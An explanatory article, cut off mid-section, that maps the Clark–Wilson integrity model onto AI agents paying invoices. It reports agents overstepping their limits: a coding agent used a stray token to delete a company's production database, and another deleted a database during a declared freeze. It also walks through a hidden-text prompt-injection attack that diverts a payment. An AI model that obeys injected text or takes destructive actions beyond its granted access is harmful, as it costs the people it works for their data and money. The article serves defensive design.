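# The Clark–Wilson integrity model applied to tool use by AI agents

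## What is the Clark–Wilson model, and what is a tool-using agent?

The Clark–Wilson model is a set of nine rules for keeping the records in a computer system correct. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, described it in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They based it on the methods accountants used to protect ledgers from theft and error long before computers existed. The model rests on well-formed transactions and separation of duty. A well-formed transaction changes data only through programs that someone has examined and approved. Separation of duty divides an operation so that no single party can complete it alone.

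An AI agent is a language model connected to programs that it can run, and a company can use one to handle the kind of records that Clark and Wilson had in mind. For example, an agent might read invoices that arrive by email, enter them in the ledger and pay them. The language model decides which program to run and what to enter into it, as a clerk would in an ordinary accounts department. Before deciding, it reads messages that anyone who knows the email address can send.

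### Correct records and secret documents

In the 1980s, much of the computer security research in the United States served the military. The Department of Defense's criteria for rating computer systems, known as the Orange Book, dealt mostly with preventing unauthorized disclosure. Each document has a level of secrecy and each user has a clearance, and the system compares the two before it lets the user read the document.

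Clark and Wilson argued that when a business processes data to run its operations and control its assets, the main concern is instead the integrity of the data. For example, an accounts clerk is entitled to read the ledger, so a control on reading does nothing. The company fears that the clerk will enter a payment to a supplier who does not exist, or type 12,000 instead of 1,200. Both the fraud and the mistake make the ledger wrong, and the model's rules do not distinguish between them.

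Some readers took the contrast to mean that the military does not care whether its data is right. Clark and Wilson rejected that reading in a reply to their critics, writing that they had hoped a single system might one day suit both sectors. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) includes both the criticism and the reply.

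### The parts of the model in a set of books

Double-entry bookkeeping was Clark and Wilson's standing example, and the model is easiest to learn from it. A bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. Say a company buys office chairs and receives an invoice for $1,200. The bookkeeper debits the furniture account by $1,200 and credits accounts payable, the account for money the company owes, by the same sum. When the company pays, the bookkeeper debits accounts payable by $1,200 and credits cash. However many transactions follow, one equation should hold:

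$$\text{total debits} = \text{total credits}$$

Other businesses have their own equations. In *The Clark-Wilson Model*, a lecture for students at the University of Texas, Young gives a bank's daily equation, in which the opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the closing funds.

The ledger is a **constrained data item** (CDI), which is data whose integrity the policy protects and which only certified procedures may change. The company's register of approved suppliers, with their bank account numbers, would be another. An **unconstrained data item** (UDI) is data whose integrity the policy does not guarantee, such as the figures a clerk types or an invoice that arrives by email. A UDI may be accurate, but nobody has yet established that it is.

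A **transformation procedure**, or TP, is a program certified to take the CDIs from one valid state to another. A state is valid if it meets the company's written integrity specification. The TP that records the payment for the chairs enters the debit and the credit together. If the computer fails halfway, the TP must leave the ledger as it was, since one entry without the other would put the books out of balance. An **integrity verification procedure**, or IVP, checks whether the CDIs are in a valid state at the moment it runs. A simple IVP checks that total debits equal total credits, and a better one compares the cash account with the bank's statement.

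Certification is a judgement, made by people outside the running system, that a program does what the policy demands. Enforcement is what the system itself guarantees while it runs. Clark and Wilson used "certification" loosely for any method of assurance that suits the setting, and they later regretted the choice of word because the Orange Book had already given it a narrow technical meaning.

### The nine rules

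Five of the rules cover certification and are labeled C, and four cover enforcement and are labeled E. Clark and Wilson wanted to rely on the enforcement rules as much as possible, because certification is much harder to achieve. The table paraphrases the rules, with examples from a company that pays invoices.

| Rule | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | IVPs confirm that the CDIs are in a valid state at the time the IVPs run. | An error that sits in the ledger for years because nobody compares it with anything. |
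| C2 | Every TP takes valid CDIs to a valid state. Someone certifies this for each TP and for the CDIs it may handle. | A faulty payment program that credits cash and forgets the matching debit. |
| C3 | The list of who may run which TP on which data keeps duties separate. | A clerk who invents a supplier and then pays it. |
| C4 | Every TP writes to an append-only log enough information for a reader to reconstruct the operation. | A change to the books that nobody can trace. |
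| C5 | A TP that takes a UDI as input performs a valid transformation or none at all, for any possible value of that input. | A malformed or malicious invoice that corrupts the ledger. |
| E1 | The system lets only certified TPs change CDIs, and each TP only the CDIs on its list. | Someone who opens the ledger file in a text editor and alters a balance. |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, TP and CDIs, and runs nothing outside it. | A warehouse worker who starts the payment program. |
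| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a TP. | A stranger who gives the clerk's name. |
| E4 | Only the person with authority to certify may change the lists, and that person may not run the TPs in question. | A programmer who writes a payment program, approves it and uses it. |

Rule E2 departs from the Orange Book, whose basic unit was a pair of a subject, such as a user, and an object, such as a file. Pairs let the system record that the clerk may change the ledger, but not that the clerk may do so by entering an invoice and may not do so by writing off a debt. The system needs a triple of user, program and data to record that distinction. This access control triple became the model's most recognisable feature.

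Under rule C5, an examiner who certifies the invoice-entry program cannot assume that the clerk will type sensible values. The amount may be negative or contain letters, the supplier number may belong to nobody, and the invoice may be one the company paid last month. For every possible value, the program must either turn the input into a proper ledger entry or reject it and leave the CDIs unchanged. This applies however unlikely the value is, so the certification is wrong if the program mishandles even one input that no honest clerk would ever type.

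Clark and Wilson's model allows a UDI to be turned into a CDI, which also distinguishes it from an older integrity model that Kenneth Biba set out in a 1977 report for the US Air Force. Biba gave every program and every piece of data a level of integrity. A program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it, so low-integrity data can never contaminate high-integrity data. A business cannot follow this rule strictly, because the emailed invoice is low-integrity data and its contents have to reach the ledger. Clark and Wilson allow this and require the procedure that upgrades the data to be certified. The two models still overlap. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarised the 1987 workshop for Katzke and Ruthberg, saw in Clark and Wilson's model a two-level version of Biba's, with CDIs on the upper level, UDIs on the lower, and a trusted program to move data up. Theodore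 Lee, another participant, showed that Biba-style labels could enforce the Clark–Wilson rules. One of the working groups agreed that this was possible but thought the fit was forced.

### Why the rules should keep the books valid

The rules together support an argument by induction. An IVP first confirms that the books are in a valid state. Each TP is certified to keep valid books valid, and the enforcement rules allow only TPs to change the books. The books therefore remain valid after any number of transactions. The company can examine the programs that make entries instead of every entry, which is less work because there are far fewer programs than entries.

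That argument alone hardly requires an IVP. As Clark and Wilson pointed out in their reply, a system with no data is valid by definition, so a company could start from an empty ledger and rely on TPs from then on. They agreed with a critic that the IVP is only necessary if one distrusts the rest of the method, but they kept it as a second check. Accountants exercise good controls all year and still hold an annual audit, and it is harder for a thief to defeat both than to defeat either one.

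### Books that balance and books that are true

Books can balance and still be false. If a clerk pays a cousin $1,200 for chairs that nobody delivered, the payment program debits accounts payable and credits cash, and the totals agree. The records still have internal consistency, which is agreement with one another, but they lack external consistency, which is agreement with the world.

Clark and Wilson gave much more room to external consistency in their later paper "Evolution of a Model for Computer Integrity", printed in full in Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989). They complained that researchers had concentrated on what happens inside the computer, and that the purpose of the IVP and of separation of duty had become blurred. In their example, if the inventory record gives the wrong number of items in a storeroom, it hardly matters that the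 balance sheet correctly uses the value from that record. Because a computer cannot inspect the storeroom, it can preserve integrity only after somebody outside it has checked the data against the facts.

The 1989 paper describes three places where that check enters the model. One is the IVP, if it includes work outside the computer. *Commercial Security*, a page from the Cambridge computer laboratory, gives the standard cases of counting the stock and comparing it with the stock list, or counting the money and comparing it with the ledger. Another is the certification of TPs, because Clark and Wilson now require the examiner to establish both that the program meets its specification and that the specification matches the real process. A program that calculates depreciation may follow its specification exactly and still be wrong if the specification uses the wrong method.

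Separation of duty is the remaining mechanism, and the model relies on it most. In a purchasing department, for example, one person requests chairs, another issues the order, a third signs for the delivery and a fourth authorises the payment. The person who signs for the delivery can see whether the chairs arrived. If all four record only what they know first-hand, several people would have to tell the same lie to produce a false set of records. Someone who did all four jobs could make the records agree with each other even if they didn't match what happened. Clark and Wilson required several people because a computer can't check for itself whether its records match events outside it.

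Clark and Wilson considered two people performing the same act, such as two officers launching a nuclear missile, to be among the weakest forms of separation of duties. They preferred that the parties have different motives and see different things, as when a clerk in the accounting department starts a transfer of funds and a supervisor in the treasury releases it. They also worried about identity, because the rules separate people but the computer can only distinguish accounts. A user who borrows a colleague's password can act as two people in the system, which defeats the separation of duties. The 1989 paper therefore calls passwords unrealistic for any system with high expectations of integrity and recommends a physical device that answers a cryptographic challenge. Lending someone a device is a less casual act than telling them a password over the phone.

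### What the critics found

The 1987 paper drew enough attention that 38 researchers, system designers and security managers met at Bentley College in Massachusetts that October to critique it. According to Parker and Neumann in Katzke and Ruthberg, they judged the model a useful first approximation that was neither fully consistent nor complete. The closing session was more negative, but its organisers had allowed only negative comments, so it is weak evidence of what the participants thought overall.

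Several of the objections were that some rules were redundant. The group on auditing wanted to delete E1, E4 and C3 because E2 already covered them. The group on assurance, which asked how anyone could come to trust such a system, had a somewhat different list that included C5, because C2 implied it. That may be logically correct, since a TP that corrupts the ledger when given a strange input does not preserve valid states, as C2 requires. But an examiner with only C2 to go by could easily test the program on nothing but ordinary invoices, which C5 forbids.

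The assurance group looked at several existing and planned operating systems, found some that could enforce the E rules, and declared that half of the problem solved. Its main complaint was about the other half, and it had severe doubts above all about the induction. A program can keep the data it touches consistent and still make the system as a whole inconsistent. For example, a company might keep a ledger and a separate account for each supplier. A program that enters an invoice only in the ledger leaves the ledger in balance, so an examiner who looks only at the ledger will pass the program. But the supplier accounts now add up to less than the ledger shows the company owes. The group also observed that if "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts freely as long as they do it in matching pairs. It asked for a worked example from a real business or, failing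 that, a machine-checked proof for even a trivial system.

The group doubted the IVP as well. A programmer would probably write it as a mirror image of the TP it is supposed to check, working from the same specification. Most errors in specifications are omissions, and whatever the specification leaves out, both programs will miss. The second check would then be an illusion. (An IVP that sends someone to count the chairs does not have this weakness, which is perhaps the best argument for insisting on the external kind.)

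Two more of the group's objections apply directly to paying invoices. The first is that the proper division of duties can depend on an amount in the data, so nobody can fix it in advance when drawing up the list for E2. Many companies, for example, ask for one signature on a cheque under $1,000 and two on a larger one. The second is that the model seemed to assume a single authority that certifies everything, such as a large corporation with its own accounting system. When two companies exchange purchase orders and invoices electronically, no single authority certifies both companies' systems.

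In their reply, Clark and Wilson conceded that "framework" might be a better word than "model", since their rules combine things a system can enforce with things only people can judge. They called separation of duty probably the least well understood part. They also saw a danger in relying on privileged people to register users, validate TPs and fill in complicated lists. Somebody will eventually fill in a list wrongly, and they wanted that mistake to block an action instead of permitting one.

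The 1989 paper kept the nine rules and added to them. It describes four ways a system can protect data. The system can prevent all changes, which suits a message in transit. It can bind data to its author, which suits an essay on market opportunities, because an essay has no arithmetic to check and the reader's best assurance is knowing who wrote it. It can let only certified programs (TPs) change the data, which suits ledgers. Or it can require two people to take part in a change. Clark and Wilson also wanted the system to record who carried out each step of a purchase, so that a manager could reassign staff from day to day without letting one person perform two steps that should be separate. They did not know how to build this into an operating system, and they marked it optional in their draft criteria for rating computers.

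Ruthberg and Polk reported on a second workshop, held in January 1989. Its 66 participants could not agree on a definition of data integrity, but they agreed that separation of duty needed more research and that someone should work out how to implement the access triples. The participants who compared formal models concluded that no completely satisfactory model of integrity yet existed.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

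A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. It cannot read or change a ledger on its own. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to ordinary programs, called tools, and gives it a written description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Arguments are the values a program needs to run, such as an amount or a supplier number.

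When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, that request is a **tool call**. For the chairs it might look like this:

`pay_invoice(supplier="V-2041", invoice="8817", amount=1200.00)`

The model has only produced a line of text. Code around the model reads the line, runs the payment program with those three values and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next output. An agent is this loop, repeated until the model indicates that the task is done or the code stops it. Because ordinary code runs between the request and the program, a developer can add checks there that inspect a call and refuse it.

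In the chairs example, the loop might run four times. The model calls one tool to fetch the new email and gets back the text of the invoice. It calls a second to look up the supplier in the register and gets back the number V-2041. It calls a third to enter the invoice in the ledger and a fourth to pay it. In a conventional accounts program, a programmer fixes that order in advance, and the values come from fields in a form. The agent's model chooses both the order and the values, and it may choose differently the next time an identical invoice arrives. It can also make mistakes without being attacked, such as reading 1,200 as 12,000.

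In **prompt injection**, an attacker places text in material that the agent reads, and the text causes the model to act for the attacker. The attack is possible because the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and a stranger's email all reach the model as text. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to follow the company's instructions and treat the email only as information. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but it is much weaker than the guarantee of rule E1, under which the system refuses any change to protected data that isn't made by a procedure certified for that data.

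An attacker who wants the $1,200 could send an invoice that looks like the supplier's own, with a sentence added in tiny white type on the white page. The sentence might say that the supplier has changed banks and that whoever processes the invoice should update the register and pay the new account at once. A clerk would see only an invoice for chairs, but software that extracts the file's text would pass the hidden sentence to the model, which may then call the tool that edits the register and then the tool that pays. The attacker needs only the address where suppliers send their bills, not a password or an account on the company's computers.

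## Which parts of an agent system play which part in the model?

Take a company with $50,000 in cash. It owes a vendor $4,200 on one invoice and has no other debts, so the owners' share, which accountants call equity, is $45,800. The books satisfy this equation:

$$\underbrace{50{,}000}_{\text{cash}} = \underbrace{4{,}200}_{\text{owed to vendors}} + \underbrace{45{,}800}_{\text{equity}}$$

Paying the invoice takes $4,200 off both sides and leaves 45,800 = 0 + 45,800. The company has an agent that reads the invoices vendors send by email and can call a tool to pay them:

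`pay_invoice(invoice_id, account, amount)`

The tool sends the amount to the bank account and records the payment in the ledger. In the chairs example, the model gave a supplier number, but here it gives the bank account itself, so it chooses where the money goes.

The ledger and the vendor registry, which lists each approved vendor's bank account, are CDIs. The emails are UDIs, even those from vendors the company has paid for years. The table shows which role each remaining part plays.

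| Part of the model | In the invoice system | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| CDI | The ledger, the vendor registry and the log | The bank holds the actual cash. The ledger only records it. |
| UDI | Emails, attached invoices and anything a clerk types | The agent needs the contents of UDIs to do its job. |
| TP | `pay_invoice` | The company can undo a ledger entry, but it may not get money back from a bank. |
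| IVP | A nightly program that tests the equation and compares the cash figure with the bank statement | It finds a wrong payment after the money has gone. |
| Certifier | A financial controller who examines `pay_invoice` with an engineer and may not run it | The controller can study the tool's code but cannot predict the model's calls. |
| User | The clerk who starts the agent, or an account that the company creates for the agent | Rule E2 needs one name, and there are two candidates. |
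| List of permitted triples | A file stating which account may run which tool on which data | It has no column for the email that prompted a call. |
| Enforcement | The gate, which is ordinary code outside the model that every tool call must pass, plus the database's own permissions | It works only if the agent has no other route to the data. |
| Log | An append-only record of each call, its arguments, the account and the result | It shows which call ran, but not which text led the model to request it. |

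The language model is missing from the table because Clark and Wilson's rules have no obvious place for it. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a similar difficulty comparing agents with operating systems. They studied agents such as OpenClaw, which run continuously on a user's machine with access to its files and passwords. They matched the language model's context window, the text available to it at any moment, to the private memory that an operating system gives each running program. But an operating system keeps programs out of each other's memory, whereas nothing in the context window separates the user's request from the contents of a stranger's file.

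### User, program or input

One option is to treat the language model as a user who runs TPs, as a clerk does. The company creates an account for the agent and adds the triple of agent, `pay_invoice` and ledger to the list that rule E2 requires. The code around the model can satisfy rule E3 by presenting a secret key, which identifies the program that sent the request but doesn't show what the model had just read. Rule C5 still covers the three arguments, because typed values are UDIs whoever types them. But the company has to trust the model's decision to pay, because the rules let an authorised user run a certified program without giving a further reason. Clark and Wilson could accept this because they divided the work among people who had seen different things, such as the person who signed for the delivery. The model has seen only text, some of which came from the party requesting payment.

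The company could instead treat the model as part of a TP. The certified program is then the whole agent, which takes in an email and produces a ledger entry. E2 and E3 become simple to meet, because the triple names the clerk, who logs in and starts the program. But C5 becomes nearly impossible to meet, because the examiner would have to certify that the agent makes either a valid entry or none for any possible email. Reading the code helps little, because the model's behaviour comes from numbers it learned in training, and testing covers only the emails that somebody thought of. A new version of the model would also need a new certificate.

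Niu and colleagues' measurements give some idea of how far current agents are from that standard. They ran 406 attacks on working copies of three agent platforms with five language models, and between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination of platform and model. These rates don't measure errors in paying invoices, because the researchers checked whether planted credentials leaked, and some attacks used malicious add-ons that bypass the model altogether. Even so, a single mishandled email is enough to break C5, and every combination let some attacks through.

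The remaining option is to treat the language model as a source of UDIs, which makes its tool call untrusted text. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines the construction of a tool call as selecting an operation and deriving its argument values from the available context. If that context includes a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced the choice of tool as well as the values. The language model therefore gets no entry in the E2 list. The triple names the person or account on whose behalf the gate runs the tool, and E3 requires that person or account to be authenticated. C5 now applies to `pay_invoice` alone, which must make a valid change or none for any three values it receives. Because `pay_invoice` is an ordinary program, an examiner has a realistic chance of establishing that it meets this requirement.

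Treating the model's output as a UDI requires the least trust because showing that the books stay valid then requires no assumption about the model. Even if the company replaces the model or an attacker takes full control of its output, the books will still balance as long as `pay_invoice` was correctly certified and nothing else can change the ledger. A developer could instead put the model inside a TP that checks the model's output before changing anything. An examiner could certify that program, but only by relying on the check and assuming nothing about the output, so the model would still be a source of UDIs within the program.

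The disadvantage is that the books would also balance after a transfer of $4,200 to a thief's account. If the model's call is only data, it cannot also be permission to pay, so that permission must come from elsewhere. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) therefore checks authority over the protected arguments separately from authority to make the call.

### Whose wish the triple records

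Suppose the clerk tells the agent to pay this week's invoices, and the agent works under the clerk's login. One email contains a hidden sentence with a new bank account, and the model calls `pay_invoice` with that account. The system looks up the triple and finds that the clerk may run this program on this ledger, so the payment goes through. The log accurately records that the clerk paid the invoice, but it does not identify the attacker who wanted the payment.

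In computer security, a program in this position is called a **confused deputy**. It holds authority from one party, and somebody without that authority gets it to act for them. The triple of user, program and data worked for Clark and Wilson because the person who had the right to run the program was also the person who chose to run it. A forged invoice can deceive a clerk too, but then the payment has passed through the judgement of someone the company can train and question. Clark and Wilson already worried about borrowed passwords, and an agent running under the clerk's login borrows the clerk's identity by design.

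Giving the agent its own account helps, because the company can keep the agent out of the payroll even if the clerk has access, and the log will distinguish the agent's payments from the clerk's. But it doesn't solve the problem, because the clerk's instruction and the attacker's sentence both reach the tool through the agent's account. Niu and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the agents they examined, which use one shared set of credentials for outgoing calls regardless of where the request came from, and give text in a document the same authority as the user's instruction.

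The obvious repair is to add a fourth entry to the triple for the source of the request, but this entry is hard to fill in. The model produces one line of text from everything in its context, and nothing in that line marks which sentence caused it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* partially solves a related problem, the leaking of private information, with a monitor that tracks where values came from and checks the purpose, the destination and each field before a tool runs. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues for a broader standard, that the whole path from a user's intention to the executed action must be correct, and divides it into four conditions covering instructions, data flow, judgement and tools. A list of triples controls only the end of that path, where a named account runs a named program.

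### Tools that bypass the certified programs

Rule E1 lets only certified TPs change the CDIs. Many agents break it as soon as someone installs them, especially agents that write software, because developers give them a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. Others have a tool that sends any statement to a database in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. If the agent's database account can write to the ledger, the model can request this:

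`UPDATE balances SET amount = 45800 WHERE name = 'cash'`

The statement takes $4,200 out of cash but leaves the debt in place, so the left side of the equation is now $45,800 and the right side is still $50,000. The company cannot solve this by certifying the SQL tool as a TP, because C5 would require every possible statement to produce a valid result, including this one. It has to remove the tool or run it under a read-only account. It also has to consider any passwords and keys the agent might find, because with a shell and a key the model can reach systems not listed among its tools.

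According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, on April 24, 2026, a coding agent made a single call to the cloud provider Railway that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours, during which rental businesses lost access to bookings and customer records.

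The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reproduced much of it. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a string that works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it authorized every operation in Railway's API.

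Railway's account agrees on the main points. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the token had the broadest access available and that Railway's software treated the request like one from any other script. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data, and Crane confirmed the recovery two days after the deletion. The apology the agent wrote when Crane asked for an explanation got most of the headlines, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because a model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the call.

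Rule E3 held because the token was genuine. E2 restricted almost nothing, because the token permitted every operation on everything in the account. Whether the deletion broke E1 depends on whose system is considered. Railway had written the deletion program, and it worked as Railway intended. For PocketOS, though, the bookings were protected data, and wiping the storage underneath them bypassed every program the company used to change a booking. Critics of the model had warned in 1987 that no single authority certifies the systems of two companies that work together. PocketOS could have enforced E1 perfectly inside its own software and still lost the database, because it also needed to control what a Railway token could do.

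Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through the programming interface would also wait 48 hours. The delay makes a mistake recoverable but does not stop an agent from making it. Abdelwahab also recommended that agents connect through a Railway server with a fixed set of tools and no tokens on disk, and claimed that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" there. That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools limits an agent only if it has no access to a shell or another token.

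Written instructions protect even less. The apology quoted a rule in the agent's instructions against destructive git (version-control) commands unless the user asked for them. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a declared "code and action freeze". Whatever form the freeze took, the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

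### An agent that cannot change the ledger

A developer can also design the system so that running the language model changes nothing. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes such a design, called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only the part of the records that its job requires and can only return a proposed action. Separate code works out how that action would change the records and tests the result against a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. It then commits the change, rejects it or refers it to a person. Sterling calls this code the meta-agent, although it is an ordinary checklist with no language model in it.

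Sterling writes the step that consults an agent as follows:

$$\langle \text{coordinate},\, s,\, \omega \rangle \longrightarrow \langle (r,a),\, s',\, \omega' \rangle, \qquad s' = s$$

Here $s$ is the state of the system before the step, including the protected records, the log and the queue of proposals awaiting a person. The sequence $\omega$ contains all the answers that will arrive from outside, such as the language model's outputs, and $\omega'$ is what remains of it after the step. The step produces a proposed action $a$ from the agent in role $r$, and the state afterwards, $s'$, equals $s$. In the invoice system, if cash is $50,000 before the model runs and the model proposes a payment of $4,200, cash is still $50,000 afterwards. This is true for every possible $\omega$, even if an attacker wrote every word of the model's output.

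The proof takes one line because the rule that defines the step copies $s$ across. A longer result builds on it and shows by induction that if the records satisfy the invariants at the start, they always will. This holds because only an approval can change the records, and the meta-agent approves a change only after the resulting state has passed every invariant. Clark and Wilson made nearly the same argument, but they needed someone to certify each TP. Sterling's program for computing a change can be faulty or malicious, because the meta-agent tests each result before committing it.

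This makes integrity depend on which invariants are on the list. Suppose the model misreads $4,200 as $42,000. Paying that amount would reduce cash to $8,000 and the debt to the vendor to −$37,800. The equation would still hold, since −37,800 + 45,800 = 8,000. A meta-agent that checks only that equation would commit the payment, so the company also needs an invariant that its debt to a vendor is never negative.

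Sterling's theorem also assumes E1. In the mathematics, an agent can act only by returning a proposal. The proof does not cover the sandbox and other code that must make this true on a real computer. If someone gave such an agent a shell on a machine with the PocketOS token on its disk, the theorem would remain correct but would no longer describe the system. Sterling recommends a separate monitoring layer around each agent because real software has bugs. The person who handles referred proposals can also approve a change that violates the invariants. Sterling discloses that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, which is a reason for caution about the longer ones. A reader can check the one-line proof directly against the rule.

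The state $s$ contains records, so the result does not cover actions in the outside world. If a tool sent money to a bank while the model was still working out its proposal, the money would be gone even though the ledger had not changed. *SecureClaw* (2026) extends the separation to such actions. Its agent can plan and compose tool calls but cannot turn a proposal into an external action by itself. A trusted gateway also keeps the raw invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. In such a design, a call to `pay_invoice` would be a request, and the bank would receive nothing until code outside the agent had accepted it.

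## What does it mean to certify a tool when a language model picks the arguments?

If every tool that can reach the ledger satisfies C2 and C5, Clark and Wilson's argument by induction still holds when a language model picks the arguments. The proof takes a few lines, but establishing its assumptions and writing down what counts as valid take more work.

### The condition and the proof

Let $S$ be the set of all states the CDIs could be in, and let $V$ be the set of valid ones. Let $U$ be the set of all inputs a tool could receive, however strange. A tool is then a function $t$ that takes the current state and an input and returns the next state. It satisfies rules C2 and C5 if

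$$t(s,u) \in V \quad \text{for every } s \in V \text{ and every } u \in U$$

A tool that rejects an input leaves the state unchanged, so $t(s,u) = s$, and a rejection always satisfies the condition. The phrase "for every $s \in V$" comes from C2, and "for every $u \in U$" comes from C5.

Now let an agent make a series of calls. The ledger starts in state $s_0$, and call number $n$ runs the tool $t_n$ on the input $u_n$:

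$$s_{n+1} = t_n(s_n, u_n)$$

An IVP has confirmed that $s_0$ is valid. Suppose $s_n$ is valid. The tool $t_n$ turns a valid state into a valid state for every input, including $u_n$, so $s_{n+1}$ is valid. By induction, the ledger is valid after any number of calls.

An attacker may choose each call after seeing the results of all the earlier ones. Let $h_n$ be the record of calls and results so far, and let $A$ be whatever picks the next call, so that $(t_n, u_n) = A(h_n)$. $A$ could be a well-behaved language model, a hijacked one or a random process. The induction uses no property of $A$, so an attacker cannot make the ledger invalid by learning from rejected calls.

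The condition still allows useless and destructive tools. A tool that rejects every call satisfies it, and so does one that erases the books, because an empty ledger balances. An examiner can rule out erasure by also requiring that the log after a call begin with the full log from before it. The same induction then shows that no sequence of calls removes an entry. The examiner needs a separate test to check whether the tool does anything useful.

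### The $4,200 payment, case by case

Suppose the company's specification has three parts. Cash must equal debts plus equity, cash must not fall below zero, and the unpaid balance of an invoice must lie between zero and the invoice's original amount. Paying the $4,200 invoice produces these entries:

| Account | Debit | Credit | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable | 4,200 | | 4,200 | 0 |
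| Cash | | 4,200 | 50,000 | 45,800 |
| Equity | | | 45,800 | 45,800 |

To certify the program, the examiner replaces the numbers with letters. Let $C$ be cash, $L$ total debts, $E$ equity, $b$ the unpaid balance of the chosen invoice and $a$ the amount in the call. If $C = L + E$ before the payment, then afterwards

$$C - a = (L - a) + E$$

This holds for every $a$, including negative ones, so the balance equation doesn't rule out any value of $a$. The program therefore needs its own checks. Before making either entry, it confirms that the invoice exists, that $a$ is a number, that $0 < a \le b$ and that $a \le C$. If any check fails, it stops without changing the ledger.

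The misread amount of $42,000 is more than $b$, so the program rejects it. An amount of −$4,200 would raise the unpaid balance to $8,400 on an invoice for $4,200, and the program rejects that too. If the model sends the same correct call twice, $b$ is zero the second time, so the program rejects the repeat. Every call either passes all the checks, in which case the algebra shows that the new state is valid, or fails one and changes nothing. The proof therefore covers every member of $U$ without the examiner running the program, but it does not cover the choice of bank account.

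### What the proof takes for granted

The induction assumes a valid starting state, no other route to the data, calls that run one at a time, a correct specification, and tools that do only what they declare. If the ledger already contains an error, the condition does not apply, because it covers only tools that start from a valid state. If the agent can find a key like the one used to delete PocketOS's database, it can bypass the certified tools.

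The requirement that calls run one at a time is easy to overlook. Suppose the company has $50,000 in cash and owes $4,200 on one invoice and $3,000 on another, so its equity is $42,800. The agent requests both payments at once, and both copies of the program read the cash balance as $50,000. One subtracts $4,200 and writes $45,800. The other subtracts $3,000 from the original $50,000 and overwrites the new balance with $47,000. Both debts are now zero, so the books don't balance, with $47,000 in assets against $42,800 in equity. Each copy would have been correct if it had run alone. Databases have locks and transactions that prevent this error, but the examiner has to confirm that the tool uses them.

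The function $t$ also leaves out the instruction that a real payment tool sends to a bank. If the bank pays and the computer then fails before the program updates the ledger, the ledger is still valid but omits the payment. The program can reduce this risk by recording the payment as pending before it contacts the bank, so that a later check can determine whether the bank paid.

### Valid payments that empty the account

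A specification can also be wrong because it leaves something out. After the company has paid the genuine invoice, it has $45,800 in cash and no debts. Suppose the agent also has a certified tool that enters new invoices. An attacker emails a forged one for $4,200 in a vendor's name. Entering it adds a debt and an expense, and the expense reduces equity:

$$45{,}800 = 4{,}200 + 41{,}600$$

Paying it reduces both cash and the debt:

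$$41{,}600 = 0 + 41{,}600$$

Both states are valid. The attacker can repeat this with nine more forged invoices until $3,800 remains. The program rejects only the eleventh, because paying it would take cash below zero. A $5,000 limit on each payment would not have stopped the attack, because every payment was below it.

The company needs a daily limit on total payments. Let $D$ be the sum paid so far today, and add $D \le 10{,}000$ to the specification. `pay_invoice` now also checks that $D + a \le 10{,}000$ and adds $a$ to $D$ when it pays. The genuine invoice brings $D$ to \$4,200, and one forgery brings it to \$8,400. A second forgery would bring it to \$12,600, so the program rejects it.

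The induction works as before because the running total is now part of the state. A condition on the current ledger can account for earlier payments only if the ledger records them. The total must be a CDI that only the payment tool can increase and only a clock can reset. If the total came from the model, an attacker could make the model output zero.

A daily limit slows the theft without preventing it. At two payments a day, the attacker would reach the same $3,800 on the sixth day. The nightly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement would not reveal the theft, because both would show the forged payments. But a person who compares invoices with deliveries would have five nights to notice. The limit also holds up a genuine invoice for $12,000 until somebody approves an exception.

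### From examining programs to proving gates

Clark and Wilson said little about how an examiner should establish these conditions for a real program. Almost two years after the model first appeared, Maria Pozzo and Steve Crocker presented a paper on certifying TPs at the January 1989 workshop that Ruthberg and Polk reported on, and they labelled it work in progress. Testing alone could not have solved the problem, because a single amount stored as a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values. An examiner therefore has to reason about cases, as in the payment example, or reduce what the program accepts.

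In 2006, Umesh Shankar, Trent Jaeger and Reiner Sailer proposed CW-Lite, a less demanding standard that requires certification only of the interfaces that filter untrusted input. For `pay_invoice`, the examiner would study the few lines that check the arguments and trust the rest. This saves a lot of work but gives up part of C2, because a program that checks its arguments perfectly but omits the matching debit would pass.

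Recent work on agents also concentrates on the filter. The gate decides whether a call may run, and the tool then carries it out. If $D(s,u)$ is the gate's decision and $e(s,u)$ is the state that the tool would produce, the two together behave like this:

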